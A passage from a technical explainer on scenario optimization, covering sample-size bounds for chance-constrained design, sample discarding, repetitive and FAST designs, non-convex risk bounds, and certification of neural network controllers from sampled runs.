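| Calafiore and Campi, early 2004 | N ≥ d/(εβ) − 1 | 199,999,999 |
| Calafiore and Campi, late 2004 | N ≥ (2/ε)ln(1/β) + 2d + (2d/ε)ln(2/ε) | 2,049 |
| Campi and Garatti, 2008 | Binomial sum up to d − 1 is at most β | 643 |
| Campi and colleagues, 2009 | N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d) | 953 |
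| Calafiore, 2010, contradictory samples possible | Binomial sum up to d is at most β | 677 |

Helly's dimension can also be much smaller than d. Zhang, Grammatico and colleagues (2016), in *On the sample size of random convex programs with structured dependence*, derived lower limits on it for chance constraints with certain structures, some of which occur in predictive control. Fewer samples mean less computation, and they also improve the achievable cost, because each sampled constraint can only restrict the design further. (Discarding a few samples after drawing them improves the cost too, but then the guarantee needs a larger N.)

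### Two controllers designed from samples

Calafiore and Campi (2006), in *The Scenario Approach to Robust Control Design*, presented the method as a way to solve many control problems that are intractable in their worst-case form. Their second paper of 2004 contains a small example. The system has two state variables and one input, and obeys ẋ = A(δ)x + Bu. Two uncertain parameters, each between −1 and 1, enter the matrix A nonlinearly. The controller is u = Kx, where K consists of two gains. For a given δ, the closed loop is stable if some positive definite matrix P satisfies

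A(δ)P + PA(δ)ᵀ + BKP + (BKP)ᵀ ≺ 0,

where "≺ 0" means that all eigenvalues of the symmetric matrix on the left are negative. In that case xᵀP⁻¹x is a Lyapunov function. The aim is to find one K and one P that work for every δ.

This condition isn't convex in K and P together, because it contains their product. The standard remedy is to treat the product as a new variable, Y = KP. The matrix then depends linearly on P and Y, so its largest eigenvalue is a convex function of them. The program minimizes an upper limit ν on that eigenvalue over all sampled δ, with bounds that prevent it from lowering ν merely by scaling up P and Y. If ν is negative, the controller is K = YP⁻¹. The variables are three in P, two in Y, and ν, so d = 6.

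For ε = 0.01 and β = 0.001, the bound available in 2004 required 5,170 samples, while the exact sum requires 1,640. Calafiore and Campi drew 5,170 pairs of parameters uniformly and obtained the gains −238.7 and −0.03, with ν of about −0.00003. The first gain is very large, and the program did not penalize control effort. On six million fresh samples, the stability condition failed at a rate of 1.15 × 10⁻⁵, almost a thousand times below the permitted 1%. This is partly because the program enforced the small margin ν, while the test counted only cases that lost the margin completely. A failure of the condition means only that this P does not prove stability for that δ, not that the closed loop is unstable, so the probability of instability may be lower still.

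In an example from Campi and colleagues, each scenario is a disturbance instead of a set of parameters. A random sine wave disturbs a known linear system, and the controller has to keep the output small over 300 time steps without exceeding a limit on the input. The output depends nonlinearly on the coefficients of a feedback controller, but a reparametrization known as internal model control makes both input and output linear in two new coefficients. With the cost limit h as a third variable, ε = 0.05 and β = 10⁻¹⁰, the formula gives 1,042 simulated disturbances. Tightening the input limit from 2 to 0.8 and then to 0.2 raised h from 0.75 to 3.61 and then to 90.94. With confidence 1 − β, at most 5% of disturbances exceed the cost limit or the input limit.

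### Why a network with 10,000 weights is out of range

Both designs become convex through a change of variables that works for linear systems with linear controllers. Training a neural network in a closed loop is not convex, as the pendulum shows. Swapping two hidden units in a network that balances the rod, together with all their weights, changes the list of weights, but the network computes the same torques and passes the same runs. Averaging the two lists gives both units the same weights. The resulting network generally computes different torques and may let the rod fall. If the problem were convex, the average of two designs that pass a run would also pass it.

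The problem remains if we fix the hidden layer and adjust only the 21 weights of the output layer. The torque is then linear in those weights for a given angle and speed. But each torque changes the angle and speed that the network receives next, so the lean after several commands is nonlinear in the weights.

Without convexity, the argument with three points on a line fails and the number of support constraints can be as large as N, so the bound on the mean and the binomial sum no longer follow. A later theory does not require convexity. It counts, after the design is complete, how many samples are needed to reproduce the design.

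The number of weights would be an obstacle even if the training problem were convex. For d = 10,000, ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁶, the formula gives 2,002,764 samples. The exact sum requires about 1.05 million, which is close to d/ε, or one million. Training would have to find the optimal weights under the constraints from all of those runs at once. Testing a trained network of the same size at the same ε and β takes 1,375 new runs without a failure.

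## What is gained by discarding samples or repeating the design?

A single extreme sample can determine the solution of a scenario program. Suppose a freak gust tips the rod to 28 degrees in one of 1,375 pendulum runs, while no other run exceeds 15. The certified limit on the lean is then 28 degrees. The engineer was willing to let 1% of future runs exceed the limit, but on average at most one in 1,376 will.

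Discarding the worst samples brings the actual risk closer to the permitted risk. Other methods design the controller using few samples and test it on the rest, which mainly saves computing time.

### Discarding samples on purpose

*A Sampling-and-Discarding Approach to Chance-Constrained Optimization* (Campi and Garatti, 2011) illustrates the gain with a small problem. Each scenario is a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the goal is to find the smallest x that covers a new number with probability at least 80%. The answer is 0.8. An engineer who doesn't know the distribution could draw 15 numbers and take the largest. The violation probability then exceeds 20% in only 3.5% of batches, but it averages about 6%, so x is usually much too large. The engineer could instead draw 552 numbers, discard the 93 largest and take the largest of the rest. The violation probability exceeds 20%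 about as rarely as before, but now averages 17%.

Their theorem covers any convex scenario program with d variables. The engineer draws N samples, discards k of them and solves the program with the others. The result satisfies V(θ) ≤ ε with confidence 1 − β if

C(k + d − 1, k) · Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ⁺ᵈ⁻¹ C(N, i) εⁱ(1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β.

When no samples are discarded (k = 0), the multiplier in front is 1 and the condition reduces to that of the basic convex theorem. Discarding samples requires one assumption beyond those of the basic theorem, that the final design violates every discarded sample. The engineer therefore cannot count samples toward k if removing them made no difference to the design.

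For d = 1 the multiplier is always 1. The condition is then the same as for the test that tolerates k failures, so with 1,661 pendulum runs the engineer may drop the largest lean and certify the second largest. (Conformal prediction leaves out the largest held-out errors in much the same way.)

With five variables, 2,000 samples, ε = 0.1 and β = 10⁻⁹, solving the inequality numerically gives k = 96. That is 4.8% of the samples, less than half the permitted risk. Campi and Garatti also give a formula that needs no numerical search:

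k ≤ εN − d + 1 − √(2εN ln((εN)ᵈ⁻¹/β)).

Here it allows only 66. The discarded fraction k/N approaches ε slowly as N grows. For the same d, ε and β, a table by Calafiore (2016) in *Foundations and Recent Developments in Scenario Optimization* gives a limit of 735 discards out of 10,000 samples (7.4%) and 3,426 out of 40,000 (8.6%).

### Where the multiplier comes from

Suppose first that the engineer decides which k samples to discard before seeing any of them. The discarded samples have no influence on the design, so if its violation probability is v, it violates all k of them with probability vᵏ. The basic theorem limits how often a design based on N − k samples has a large v. Averaging vᵏ over the values of v above ε gives at most

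[C(k + d − 1, k) / C(N, k)] · Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ⁺ᵈ⁻¹ C(N, i) εⁱ(1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ

for the probability that this particular choice is allowed and leads to a bad design. There are C(N, k) possible choices, and adding up their probabilities cancels the denominator.

Because the sum includes every possible choice of samples to discard, the engineer may use any rule to pick them. The guarantee is the same for a greedy rule, which repeatedly discards the sample whose removal improves the objective most, and an optimal rule, which finds the best set of k samples to discard.

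The multiplier accounts for this freedom. In a fully supported problem, exactly C(k + d − 1, k) different designs violate exactly k samples. For d = 5 and k = 96 there are 3,921,225 of them, and the proof counts each as a separate chance of failure. The multiplier only reduces the allowed discards from 119 to 96, because the binomial sum shrinks very quickly as k falls. Campi and Garatti proved that no bound valid for all convex problems and all removal rules can be smaller than the sum alone, so no such theorem could allow more than 119 discards here.

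Discarding samples chosen to lower the objective value also fits the design more closely to the particular batch. *Chance-constrained optimization with tight confidence bounds* (2017) shows that optimal discarding gives lower confidence than a randomized choice.

A regression example shows how much a few samples can worsen a solution. Campi and Garatti fitted a cubic curve to 2,000 random points and looked for the narrowest strip of constant vertical width around the curve that contained every point. They then discarded points greedily, with β = 10⁻¹⁰ for each strip.

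| Points discarded | Width of the strip | Bound on the probability that a new point falls outside |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.08 | 1.7% |
| 10 | 4.32 | 3.1% |
| 50 | 2.84 | 6.8% |
| 90 | 2.06 | 9.7% |

The ten points that widen the strip most, 0.5% of the data, account for 29% of its width. Campi and Garatti computed ten strips, so all ten bounds hold simultaneously with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁹, and the user can see every strip before choosing one. A later variant penalizes violations in the objective instead of deleting samples.

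### How close is the result to the best possible design?

The theorem so far limits only the risk. Campi and Garatti also prove something about the cost, but only for optimal removal. Let J(ε) be the lowest cost of any design that satisfies the chance constraint at level ε, and let ν be a margin smaller than ε. With probability at least 1 − β, the design has V(θ) ≤ ε and costs no more than J(ε − ν), provided that β is at least the left-hand side of the earlier condition plus

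Σᵢ₌ₖ₊₁ᴺ C(N, i) (ε − ν)ⁱ(1 − ε + ν)ᴺ⁻ⁱ.

This second sum is the probability that the best design for level ε − ν fails on more than k samples. If it fails on at most k, the optimal rule could have discarded those samples, so the rule's result is at least as good as that design. In the example with 552 uniform numbers and ν = 0.05, x lies between 0.8 and 0.85 with probability 86%.

With five variables, 10,000 samples and 735 optimal discards, the probability that the risk exceeds 10% or the cost exceeds J(0.06) is below one in ten million. But a fully supported problem of this size has about 12 billion designs that violate exactly 735 samples, and the engineer must find the one with the lowest cost. Campi and Garatti acknowledge that optimal removal can be impractical, and they offer no similar cost guarantee for the greedy rule. The theorem also compares the cost with another unknown optimum,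 so it does not show how much money or motor effort the design wastes. *Uncertainty Partitioning with Probabilistic Feasibility and Performance Guarantees for Chance-Constrained Optimization* (2025) still lists the lack of explicit performance bounds as a gap in sampling and discarding.

### Removing samples in batches

An engineer who gives up the freedom to choose can avoid the multiplier. Romao, Papachristodoulou and Margellos (2020), in *On the exact feasibility of convex scenario programs with discarded constraints*, solve the program with all samples, remove its d support constraints, solve again, remove the next d, and continue until they have removed k samples. They prove that

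Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ⁺ᵈ⁻¹ C(N, i) εⁱ(1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β

is then sufficient. The removed samples and the last d support constraints, k + d samples in all, are enough to rebuild the whole sequence of designs, and no other group of that size will do. The exact theorem therefore applies with k + d in place of d. For some problems the bound holds with equality. One is finding the shortest interval that contains a set of random numbers, where each step removes the smallest and the largest.

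The proof requires k to be a multiple of d and each program to be non-degenerate, meaning that its support constraints alone would give the same solution. If a program has fewer than d support constraints, the procedure fills the batch with other samples in a fixed order, and removing these may not improve the cost. However, the final design no longer has to violate every discarded sample.

For the numbers used above, the engineer can remove 115 samples in batches of five, compared with 96 under the general theorem. In a production-planning example with ten variables and 2,000 samples, the new bound improved the objective by about 4% at ε = 0.08. It brought no improvement for ε up to 0.03, where so few discards are allowed that removing ten at a time is too coarse. The saving in computation is larger. Removing 100 samples with ten variables requires solving 11 programs with Romao and colleagues'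 method and 1,101 with the greedy rule. The greedy rule may still reach a better objective in some problems, because it picks each sample for its effect on the objective. *Probabilistic feasibility guarantees for convex scenario programs* (Romao, Margellos and Papachristodoulou, 2023) extended the analysis to any number of discarded samples.

### Designing on few samples and testing on many

Discarding samples makes the optimization larger, since N has to grow to keep the guarantee. Some convex programs, particularly those with matrix inequalities, are already hard to solve with a few thousand sampled constraints. Checking a finished design on a sample takes much less computation.

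Repetitive scenario design, which Calafiore (2016), in *On Repetitive Scenario Design*, introduced, takes advantage of this. The engineer solves a scenario program with a deliberately small N, tests the result, and starts again with fresh samples if the test fails. Let B(ε) be the binomial sum from the basic theorem, which bounds the probability that one round produces a design with V(θ) > ε. If the test could measure V(θ) exactly, the expected number of rounds would be at most

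1 / (1 − B(ε)).

With ten variables and ε = 0.05, a design needs 643 samples to bring B to 10⁻⁶, but only about 210 to bring it to 0.4. With B at 0.4, the expected number of rounds is at most 1.67, and the probability of needing more than 23 is below 10⁻⁹. The number of samples N cannot be much smaller, because B would then approach 1 and the number of rounds would grow without limit.

A real test uses a finite number of samples and accepts the design if the observed failure rate is at most some ε′ below ε. For a large test, the expected number of rounds is at most about 1/(1 − B(ε′)). Each round also gives a bad design another chance to pass. Calafiore bounds the probability of ever accepting one by

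B(ε) · P{a design with V(θ) = ε passes the test} / P{a round ends in acceptance},

where the last probability is the smallest that the theory allows.

Calafiore's example is a system with six state variables and 36 uncertain coefficients. The program chooses ten successive inputs that bring the state close to a target in every sampled case without using too much energy. The decision variables are these inputs and a bound on the objective, so d = 11. A single design with ε = 0.005 and β = 10⁻¹² needs 10,440 samples and took 2,790 seconds. The repetitive version used 2,000 design samples and 63,000 test samples per round, with ε′ = 0.0035. The theory limits the expected number of rounds to 9.64, but in 100 trials Calafiore needed 1.27 on average and never more than four. A trial took 224 seconds on average. In each round, solving the program typically took 173 seconds and testing the solution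 about three.

The two guarantees are not quite equal, because with 63,000 test samples the bound above is about 5 × 10⁻⁸, not the 10⁻¹² that Calafiore gives. Reaching 10⁻¹² takes about 106,000 test samples, which would add about two seconds per round, so repeating the design would still save time. Calafiore also notes in *On Repetitive Scenario Design* that separate processors can share the test.

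### Loosening the cost limit instead of starting again

If the aim is to minimize the worst sampled cost, a design that fails its test is still usable, because the engineer can simply certify a higher cost. Carè, Garatti and Campi, in *FAST*, solve the program with N₁ samples, keep the design, and draw N₂ more samples. They then raise the cost limit until it covers all N₁ + N₂. The guarantee holds if

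(1 − ε)^N₂ · Σᵢ₌₀ᵈ⁻¹ C(N₁, i) εⁱ(1 − ε)^(N₁−i) ≤ β,

where d includes the cost limit as a variable.

Only one number remains to be chosen in the second step, so N₂ never has to exceed the zero-failure bound, whatever d is. Carè and colleagues recommend about 20 samples per design variable for the first step. The total is roughly 20d + (1/ε)ln(1/β), whereas in a single design d is multiplied by 1/ε.

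In a test on a factory that allocates five machines to ten products under uncertain demand, with ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁹, a single design needed 10,580 samples and 7,760 seconds, and guaranteed a profit of 458.72. FAST used 1,000 samples and then 2,062, took 95 seconds and guaranteed 453.77, about 1% less. The user can bound this loss without running the larger program. The first step of FAST gave a profit of 477.96, which a single design on a larger sample that includes those 1,000 cannot exceed, so the loss is at most 24.19.

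Calafiore's example also minimizes a cost limit, so FAST applies to it. The table compares the methods on this example. The FAST figures are calculated from the formula, and nobody has timed FAST on this example.

| Method | Samples in each program | Samples for testing or loosening | Average total | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single design | 10,440 | None | 10,440 | 2,790 s |
| Repetitive design | 2,000 | 63,000 per round | About 82,600 | 224 s |
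| FAST | 200 | 5,513 | 5,713 | Not measured |

Repetitive design uses about eight times as many samples as a single design and finishes in a twelfth of the time, which is worthwhile only if samples are easy to obtain. FAST saves both samples and time, but its solution has a somewhat worse objective value.

FAST is harder to apply when the requirement is a limit the engineer cannot loosen, such as 30 degrees of lean. In that case, Carè and colleagues move the design in a straight line towards one known to satisfy every possible scenario, and stop as soon as the design satisfies the new samples. Switching the controller off is such a design in some control problems, but not for the pendulum, because the rod would fall.

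*Optimization for One, Feasibility for Most* (2026) takes the division between design and testing further. Its method, ACCESS, solves many programs that take little compute, each with a single scenario, and tests the resulting designs on a massive number of scenarios in parallel on graphics processors. One variant certifies the chosen design with a stated confidence. *A Posteriori Probabilistic Bounds of Convex Scenario Programs With Validation Tests* offers another way to sharpen a guarantee. Its bounds combine the test result with the number of support constraints found during the design.

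### Learning the sample size over repeated problems

A robot that replans its path every few seconds repeatedly solves nearly the same scenario program. *Online Complexity Estimation for Repetitive Scenario Design* (Berger and Jungers, 2025) uses the earlier solutions to find out how many samples the next one needs. For a fully supported problem, the Beta distribution of V(θ) depends only on d and N. Berger and Jungers replace d with an unknown number q and choose the q that best fits the violation probabilities observed so far. The fitted distribution then gives the smallest N that keeps V(θ) below ε with the desired confidence, even if the robot has never tried that N.

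In one example, the planner places 100 points along a path between moving obstacles, which makes 200 design variables, and uses only 20 samples of the obstacles' positions. The classical theorem doesn't apply because the problem isn't convex. Even if it were, the theorem would give no guarantee for 200 variables with only 20 samples.

Berger and Jungers prove that the sample size converges to the smallest adequate size if every problem in the series has the same fixed complexity and the same distribution. For non-convex problems and changing distributions, they rely on experiments. The method also requires the violation probability of every past design. If the robot has to estimate this probability by simulation, it needs additional samples, which their analysis doesn't count.

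## What replaces the formula when the design problem is not convex?

The convex theorem relies on knowing before sampling that at most d sampled constraints can determine the design. Non-convex problems have no such limit. The theory for these problems bounds the risk using the number of samples the design depends on, which the engineer counts after computing the design.

### Two variables and eleven support constraints

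*Non-convex scenario optimization* (Garatti and Campi, 2024) gives an example with two design variables, a position between 0 and 1 and a height. Each scenario is a tent whose two sides slope down at 45 degrees. The solution is the lowest point on or above every sampled tent. Together the tents form a row of peaks and valleys, so this point is at the bottom of the deepest valley.

Suppose eleven tents of equal height stand at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Every valley is 0.05 below the peaks. Removing a tent from the middle opens a valley 0.1 deep, and the solution moves there. Removing a tent at either end moves the solution to that edge, where it is also 0.1 below the peaks. All eleven tents are therefore support constraints, although d = 2, and spacing the tents more closely can make the number of support constraints arbitrarily large.

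In a convex problem, every support constraint touches the solution. In this example, most of the eleven tents are far from the solution and matter only because they block other valleys. Similarly, a pendulum run that the final network passes easily may still have affected the design by ruling out a different network.

Counting support constraints can also give too small a number. If two sampled tents coincide, removing either one leaves the design unchanged, so neither is a support constraint, but removing both may change the design. The theory therefore uses the complexity s, which is the size of the smallest support list. A support list is a group of samples that gives the same design as the full set, but no longer does if any one of them is dropped.

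### Solve first, count afterwards

Campi and Garatti (2016), in *Wait-and-judge scenario optimization*, introduced the idea for convex problems. The engineer solves the scenario program, counts s, and reads off a risk bound ε(s) from a function fixed in advance. The guarantee is

Pᴺ{V(θ) > ε(s)} ≤ β.

In their example, the program finds the smallest sphere that contains 1,000 random points in 100 dimensions. The centre and radius make 101 design variables, for which the convex theorem bounds the risk at 15.17% with β = 10⁻⁶. But only 28 points determined the sphere, which gives a lower bound on the risk of ε(28) = 6.71%. The true probability that a new point falls outside the sphere was 3.67%. In 500 repetitions, the number of points that determined the sphere ranged from 20 to 43, and the bound held every time.

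Campi and Garatti show that the observed count cannot simply replace d in the convex theorem. With d = 28, the theorem would give 5.97%, but a problem that could have had 101 support constraints and happened to have 28 has a slightly weaker guarantee than one that always has 28.

The drawback of this flexibility is that the engineer does not know the risk bound in advance. If s turns out to be large, the bound may be too weak to be useful, and no formula gives a sample size that is sure to prevent this.

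### The 2018 bound

In 2018, Campi, Garatti and Ramponi, in *A general scenario theory for non-convex optimization and decision making*, extended the idea to almost any way of choosing a design from samples. They assume only that the procedure is a fixed function of the samples and that the design passes all N of them. Their bound is

ε(s) = 1 − [β / (N · C(N, s))]^(1/(N−s)) for s < N, and ε(N) = 1.

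The proof extends the counting argument behind the second 2004 bound for convex problems. If a design computed from k samples has a risk above ε(k), it passes the other N − k with probability at most (1 − ε(k))ᴺ⁻ᵏ, and there are C(N, k) groups of that size. Here k can be anything from 0 to N − 1, so the total probability of a wrong claim is at most

Σₖ₌₀ᴺ⁻¹ C(N, k)(1 − ε(k))ᴺ⁻ᵏ.

Giving each of the N terms an equal share β/N and solving for ε(k) yields the formula.

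For N = 2,000, s = 20 and β = 10⁻⁶, the calculation is

ε(20) = 1 − exp(−(13.8 + 7.6 + 109.6)/1,980) = 6.4%.

The three terms in the exponent are the logarithms of 1/β, N and C(2,000, 20). The last is by far the largest, so the bound is loose mainly because there are about 4 × 10⁴⁷ ways to choose 20 of the 2,000 samples. Dividing β differently among the group sizes would tighten it only slightly.

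Campi and colleagues applied the bound to a linear system with uncertain coefficients. The controller chooses eight successive inputs, each a whole number from −5 to 5, to bring the state close to zero. The program minimizes a ninth variable, the largest final deviation over 1,000 sampled systems. An earlier theory for problems with whole-number variables limits the number of samples that matter to 511, which is too many for a useful guarantee. The actual count, s, was 3, which gives a bound of 3.9% on the probability that a new system ends further from zero than the worst sampled one. In 100 repetitions, s stayed between 3 and 7, and the bound held each time.

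### An interval around s/N

Twenty samples out of 2,000 is 1%, far below 6.4%, and more data does not close the gap. In *On the consistency of the risk evaluation in the scenario approach*, Garatti and Campi derived the limit of the 2018 bound when s grows in proportion to N. With s/N fixed at 1%, the bound approaches 5.5% as N increases.

The newer results make three further assumptions about how the design depends on the samples: the order of the samples does not matter, adding scenarios that the current design passes leaves it unchanged, and adding any scenario that it fails changes it. Garatti and Campi call these conditions consistency. An exact optimizer with a fixed rule for ties satisfies all three, whether or not the problem is convex.

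Garatti and Campi (2019), in *Risk and complexity in scenario optimization*, bound the risk from both sides. They solve the following equation for t:

C(N, s) tᴺ⁻ˢ = (β/2N) Σₘ₌ₛᴺ⁻¹ C(m, s) tᵐ⁻ˢ + (β/6N) Σₘ₌ₙ₊₁⁴ᴺ C(m, s) tᵐ⁻ˢ,

where the last sum runs from m = N + 1 to 4N. For s < N the equation has two solutions. One minus the smaller solution is the upper bound on V(θ). One minus the larger is the lower bound, or zero if that is negative. For N = 2,000, s = 20 and β = 10⁻⁶, the risk lies between about 0.19% and 2.8%.

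As N grows, the interval converges to s/N. Its width shrinks at least as fast as ln(N)/√N, even if s grows in proportion to N. This is almost the rate at which a failure frequency measured on fresh test data converges, although here the same samples also produced the design.

The sums over m come from a restriction that the 2018 proof does not use. If some small group of samples often produced a bad design that still passed many other samples, the same procedure would also often return that design from smaller batches. But at every batch size, the probabilities of all possible outcomes must add up to one, which limits how often this can happen. The proof that gives these sums finds the highest probability of a wrong claim within these limits at all batch sizes.

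The two-sided result also requires non-degeneracy, which means that with probability one there is exactly one support list. This is a mild condition for convex problems, but non-convex problems usually violate it. Among the tents, for instance, either of two neighbours may be enough to block the same valley. In their 2024 paper, Garatti and Campi prove an upper bound that needs only consistency. It is ε(s) = 1 − t, where t is the solution between 0 and 1 of

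C(N, s) tᴺ⁻ˢ = (β/N) Σₘ₌ₛᴺ⁻¹ C(m, s) tᵐ⁻ˢ.

For the same numbers, the bound is again about 2.8%. In a test on 500 batches of 400 random tents, the complexity ranged from 1 to 9, and the true risk was below the bound in every batch.

Without non-degeneracy, there is no useful lower bound. Campi and colleagues mention a problem that shows why, which is estimating the chance of finding a new insect species. The design is the list of species seen so far, and s is its length. Suppose an ecosystem has 100 equally common species and a biologist catches 2,000 insects. The catch almost certainly includes every species, in which case the chance of finding a new one is zero, although s/N is 5%. The problem is degenerate because any insect of a given species can represent it, so there are many support lists.

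If the problem is non-degenerate and s is known in advance never to exceed d, the binomial sum from the convex theorem remains a valid bound even without convexity. The bound can fail for degenerate problems, and the 2024 paper gives an example in which s never exceeds 2. With two samples, there is a 50% chance that the design fails on every new scenario, and otherwise it never fails. The probability of a risk above 90% is therefore 50%, but the binomial sum gives 19%.

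### Compression schemes and the preference property

In learning theory, a rule whose output can be rebuilt from a small subset of its training data is called a compression scheme. Littlestone and Warmuth introduced the idea in 1986, and their argument counts over subsets in the same way as the 2018 proof. A rule that depends on only 20 of 2,000 examples has in effect passed a test on the other 1,980.

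The preference property sharpens that argument by requiring the design to stay the same when we add a scenario it already passes. Berger (2025) calls this property stability in *Improved Compression-Based PAC Bounds for General Scenario Decision Making*. It is the second of the three consistency conditions.

Berger's proof shows in elementary steps why the property helps. Suppose that no batch ever needs more than d samples to reproduce its design. Pick a group of d samples and an intermediate number m between d and N. If the group reproduces the design from all N samples, preference implies that it also reproduces the design from any m of them that include the group. Every group of d among those m is equally likely to be the one that does so, which gives a probability of 1/C(m, d). (An extra tie-breaking step makes the group unique.) A bad design must then pass the remaining N − m samples.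 Adding over all groups gives

Pᴺ{V(θ) > ε} ≤ [C(N, d) / C(m, d)] (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ᵐ,

and the engineer may use whichever m makes the right-hand side smallest.

Setting m = d gives the old bound. For N = 2,000 and d = 20, the best m is about 754. This choice reduces the factor in front from about 4 × 10⁴⁷ to about 3.5 × 10⁸ and still leaves 1,246 samples for testing. With β = 10⁻⁶, the risk bound is about 2.7%. Berger's theorem requires the limit of 20 to be known before sampling, so it does not replace wait-and-judge when the count is known only afterwards.

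The table compares the results for N = 2,000 and β = 10⁻⁶, with 20 samples determining the design.

| Result | Main assumptions | Risk V(θ) |
|---|---|---|
| Campi and colleagues, 2018 | Design passes every sample | At most 6.4% |
| Garatti and Campi, 2019 | Consistency and non-degeneracy | 0.19% to 2.8% |
| Garatti and Campi, 2024 | Consistency | At most 2.8% |
| Berger, 2025 | Preference; design passes every sample; limit of 20 known in advance | At most 2.7% |
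| Convex theorem with d = 20 | Convexity | At most 2.4% |

There is little room left for improvement. The 2.4% bound is exact for fully supported convex problems with 20 variables, so no bound that covers all problems can be lower than that at s = 20. By comparison, a finished controller that passes 2,000 fresh runs has a bound of 0.69%.

### Letting some samples fail

Penalized relaxation is an alternative to discarding samples. It keeps them all and charges for each violation:

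minimize c(θ) + ρ Σᵢ ξᵢ, subject to f(θ, δᵢ) ≤ ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

Here c(θ) is the quantity the design should keep small, such as motor effort, and ξᵢ is the amount by which sample i breaks the requirement. For the pendulum, ξᵢ would be the number of degrees beyond 30. A larger ρ penalizes violations more heavily, and in the limit as ρ grows, the program enforces every sampled constraint.

The fraction of samples that fail is a poor estimate of the risk, because the optimizer chose θ to do well on these particular samples. The theory requires a complexity measure that counts the failures. θ alone can violate the third consistency condition, since adding a failing scenario may leave θ unchanged. Garatti and Campi therefore define the decision as θ together with the number of failed samples, a pair that always changes when a new failing scenario is added. A subset of the samples reproduces this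 pair only if it contains every failed sample and enough others to recover θ.

If 12 of 2,000 pendulum runs fail and 8 more are needed to recover the network, then s = 20. The observed failure rate is 0.6%, but the bound on the risk is 2.8%. This assumes the engineer found the exact optimum.

In a convex example, the 2019 paper considers a manufacturer with 50 workplaces, two limited resources and 2,000 sampled production conditions. When the plan had to respect the resource limits in every sample, s was 4 and the risk was between 0 and 1.4%. Garatti and Campi then tried 22 values of ρ and chose one with s = 46. Production rose by 50%, and the risk interval moved to between 0.9% and 4.7%. All 22 intervals hold simultaneously with confidence 1 − 22β, where β = 10⁻⁶.

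Garatti and Campi, in *Scenario optimization with constraint relaxation in a non-convex setup*, extended the upper bound to non-convex costs and requirements.

### Counting s in practice

Finding the smallest subset that reproduces a design can require trying an enormous number of combinations. A simpler method removes the samples one at a time, solves the problem again after each removal, and puts a sample back only if the design changes. With penalized relaxation, the method tries removing only the samples that passed. It may end with more than s samples, but ε(s) increases with s, so the larger count still gives a valid bound. With 2,000 samples, a count of 40 instead of 20 raises the 2024 bound from 2.8% to 4.3%. The engineer can also stop early and use the samples that are left.

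Even this scan requires solving the problem once for every sample. In a convex problem the engineer can skip all constraints that do not touch the solution, but the tents show why this shortcut can fail when the problem is not convex.

Solvers for non-convex problems often find only a local optimum. The 2018 theorem still applies, as long as the solver always returns the same design for the same samples in the same order. Its starting point, settings and random seed must therefore stay fixed, including when the engineer reruns the solver on a subset of the samples. The design must also pass every sample.

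A local solver may not satisfy the assumptions of the newer theorems. For example, a solver might start at position 0.5 and move downhill until it reaches the bottom of a valley. A new tent between the start and that valley could stop it early, even though the original solution lies above the new tent. Adding a scenario that the original design passes would then change the design, which violates the preference property. The engineer would have to use the 2018 bound instead, which is 6.4% in the running example.

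A more basic problem with ordinary neural network training is that each training run usually changes the weights a little, so leaving out any run gives a slightly different network. The complexity is then close to N and the bound close to 100%. Pick-to-Learn is a training method designed to keep the complexity small.

### The guarantee does not hold for each value of s

The inequality Pᴺ{V(θ) > ε(s)} ≤ β covers all possible batches together. It doesn't imply that, among the batches with s = 20, at most a fraction β lead to a design with risk above ε(20).

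The 2024 bound can hold overall and still be wrong whenever s has a particular value. Suppose the engineer starts with a default network and keeps it unless it fails on a sample. If it passes all 2,000 runs, no samples are needed to reproduce it, so s = 0 and the bound on its risk is about 0.8%. But if the default network actually fails half the time, its risk is 50% and the bound is wrong whenever s = 0. The overall guarantee still holds because such a network passes all 2,000 runs with probability 2⁻²⁰⁰⁰.

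A distribution-free bound therefore cannot hold separately for every value of s. An engineer who sees a surprisingly small count can still use the stated bound, but β remains the error rate of the whole procedure.

### Special structure and software

Some non-convex problems allow a much easier count. Gallo, Zoggia and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints*, study requirements of the form

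g(θ) ≤ b(δ),

where g and b each have q components. The uncertainty moves the limits but does not interact with the design. For each component, only the sample with the lowest limit matters, so at most q samples define the whole set of acceptable designs. The engineer finds them by taking q minimums, counts how many different samples they come from, and puts that count into the 2024 bound.

This takes almost no computation, and the engineer can do it before solving the design problem. The result covers every design that satisfies the sampled limits, including a suboptimal one from a local solver. It can be pessimistic, because it bounds the probability that a new scenario tightens any limit, even if the chosen design would still satisfy the tighter limit. Gallo and colleagues tested the method on deciding which power plants to switch on, using real demand data from Spain. The bounds were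 only somewhat looser than those from the general theory and took far less computation. The pendulum does not have this structure, because the effect of a gust depends on how the network responds.

The Scen-Opt toolbox, by Wooding and colleagues, automates the calculations for convex problems. It supports linear, quadratic and semidefinite programs, with optional penalized relaxation and regularization, which penalizes distance from a chosen reference design. Strong regularization tends to reduce the number of samples that determine the solution, and therefore the risk bound. The upper bound applies to every solution the toolbox computes, but the lower bound requires non-degeneracy. The software can check this only on the available samples, so the user has to judge whether it holds in general.

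## Can a neural network controller be certified from sampled runs?

An engineer can certify a neural network controller from sampled runs in two ways. One is to freeze the weights after training and test the network on new runs. The other is to train the network so that only a few of the training runs determine it, then use the number of those runs to bound its risk.

### Freezing the network and testing whole runs

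To test a frozen network, the engineer simulates the closed loop from start to finish for each sampled scenario and gives each run one score, such as the pendulum's largest lean. The zero-failure and binomial bounds for finished controllers then apply to these scores.

A run counts as one sample however long it is, because the pendulum's mass and hinge stay the same throughout. A longer run would reveal nothing about pendulums with other masses. But a guarantee for one-hour runs needs no more runs than a guarantee for ten-second runs.

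Karg and colleagues tested networks that steer a kite towing a boat. The kite pulls hardest when it flies low, but it must stay above 100 metres. They started from model predictive control (MPC), which plans over a short horizon with a model, applies the first input and plans again. Their robust version plans for four combinations of wind speed and glide ratio at once, so it must solve a non-convex optimization problem every 0.15 seconds. They trained networks with six hidden layers of 30 units to imitate this planner, using 80,000 pairs of states and steering commands. A network takes about 32 milliseconds per command on a low-cost microcontroller.

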